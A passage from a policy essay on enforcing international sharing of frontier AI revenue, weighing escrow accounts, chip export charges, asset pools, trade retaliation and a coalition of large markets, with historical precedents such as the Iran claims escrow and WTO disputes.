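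One penalty Justen considers is an escrow account, which holds a deposit that the payer loses if it stops paying. The account needs a holder outside the payer's control, a currency the payer cannot block, and a tribunal that decides who broke the agreement. In 1981 Iran and the United States set up such an account in the Netherlands with $1 billion of Iranian money to pay American claims against Iran. Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion despite the hostility between the two states, but Iran stopped refilling the account in the 1990s. An escrow account for AI revenue should therefore hold the full penalty from the start, because the payer could also break a promise to add money later.

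Other countries could also collect the charge at a point the payer doesn't control. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Taiwan or the Netherlands could put the charge on these exports and pay the pool directly, whatever Congress decided. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States has depended on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to enforce its own chip export controls. But Taiwan relies on American protection and would hardly risk it to fund a pool for other countries. New chip factories in the United States and China will also weaken this leverage over time.

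A pool that owns assets can keep paying after the payer leaves. If it had invested all $47.5 billion from the first three years of the royalty and paid out 5 percent a year, recipients would still receive about $2.4 billion annually. That is only a tenth of the third year's royalty, and recipients would have gone without most of the money during those three years. The pool could also lose access to assets it legally owns, depending on where they are held. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. A frontier state could likewise freeze the pool's shares in that state's AI companies, or stop those companies from paying dividends to the pool.

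Recipients could keep the right to resume AI development if the money stopped. Justen suggests that China might halt an advanced programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Resuming development takes engineers, chips and electricity, which few recipients have. A paused programme also falls further behind each year, so the threat to restart it weakens as the temptation to stop paying grows.

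The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked in a similar way. Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and could stop complying if the sanctions returned. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The right to stop complying gave Iran a way to respond but did not keep the United States in the deal. In an AI agreement, using that right would also restart the race that the payments were meant to prevent.

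Finally, recipients could withdraw trade benefits, such as low tariffs or protection for the payer's patents. Two disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) suggest that this works only for countries with large markets. After Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year into programmes for Brazilian cotton farmers. It stopped paying in 2013 and settled the dispute for $300 million the next year. In a dispute over online gambling, Antigua won the right to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, but the United States neither changed its rules nor settled.

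Like Antigua, the poorest recipients would need larger countries to retaliate for them. An agreement could require every member to withdraw the same trade benefit from any payer that defaulted. But each member would then be tempted to make a separate deal with the payer, particularly if the payer offered to keep paying that member alone.

### Starting without the United States or China

A group of other countries could start a pool by charging AI developers for sales to customers in those countries. Irwin and colleagues recommend such a coalition because the United States and China could use their economic and diplomatic power to defeat individual countries' token taxes. They point out that the European Union adopted its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. Those laws are only partial precedents because they were designed to regulate companies rather than raise revenue.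 The American investigation in July shows that even fines on technology companies can lead to a trade dispute.

The coalition would need to include large markets. A developer might leave Malawi to avoid a royalty, but it would be reluctant to leave the EU, India, Japan and Brazil together. The United States would also find it harder to put a 100 percent tariff on all of them, since American companies and shoppers depend on their goods. Even so, each member could hope to win a tariff exemption by leaving the coalition first. An EU tax also normally requires the agreement of all 27 member governments, including those that host American technology companies.

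The pool would be small at first. If coalition members accounted for 30 percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue of $108 billion, a 5 percent royalty would raise $1.6 billion a year. Rich members would probably want to keep some of the royalties from their own customers. If every member kept half, about $800 million would reach the pool, or a little over $1 for each person in low-income countries. Part of that would come from the coalition's own customers through higher prices rather than from the frontier states' revenue.

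The coalition could also begin with one frontier state. If the United States joined without China, a charge on American developers alone would give Chinese rivals a price advantage. Customers' countries could prevent this by charging developers from both states. China might be easier to recruit, since it already endorses shared benefits in principle and, according to Carbon Brief, backed the shipping framework. But many Chinese models are open, so the royalty would not cover much of their use, and China could expect influence over the pool in return for its contribution.

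The coalition could make membership attractive by crediting a frontier state's contribution against the royalty. In the example, if the United States paid $1.6 billion into the pool, members would stop charging American developers. The developers might lobby for the United States to join, because one payment by their government would replace dozens of separate tax bills.

The shipping industry has responded to regional charges in a similar way. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, was disappointed that governments failed to reach a final agreement in December. According to Gao, the chamber wants a global measure to replace national and regional carbon charges, so that its members don't pay several times for the same emissions. Its support was not enough to overcome American opposition, but AI developers have much more influence in Washington than shipowners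 do.
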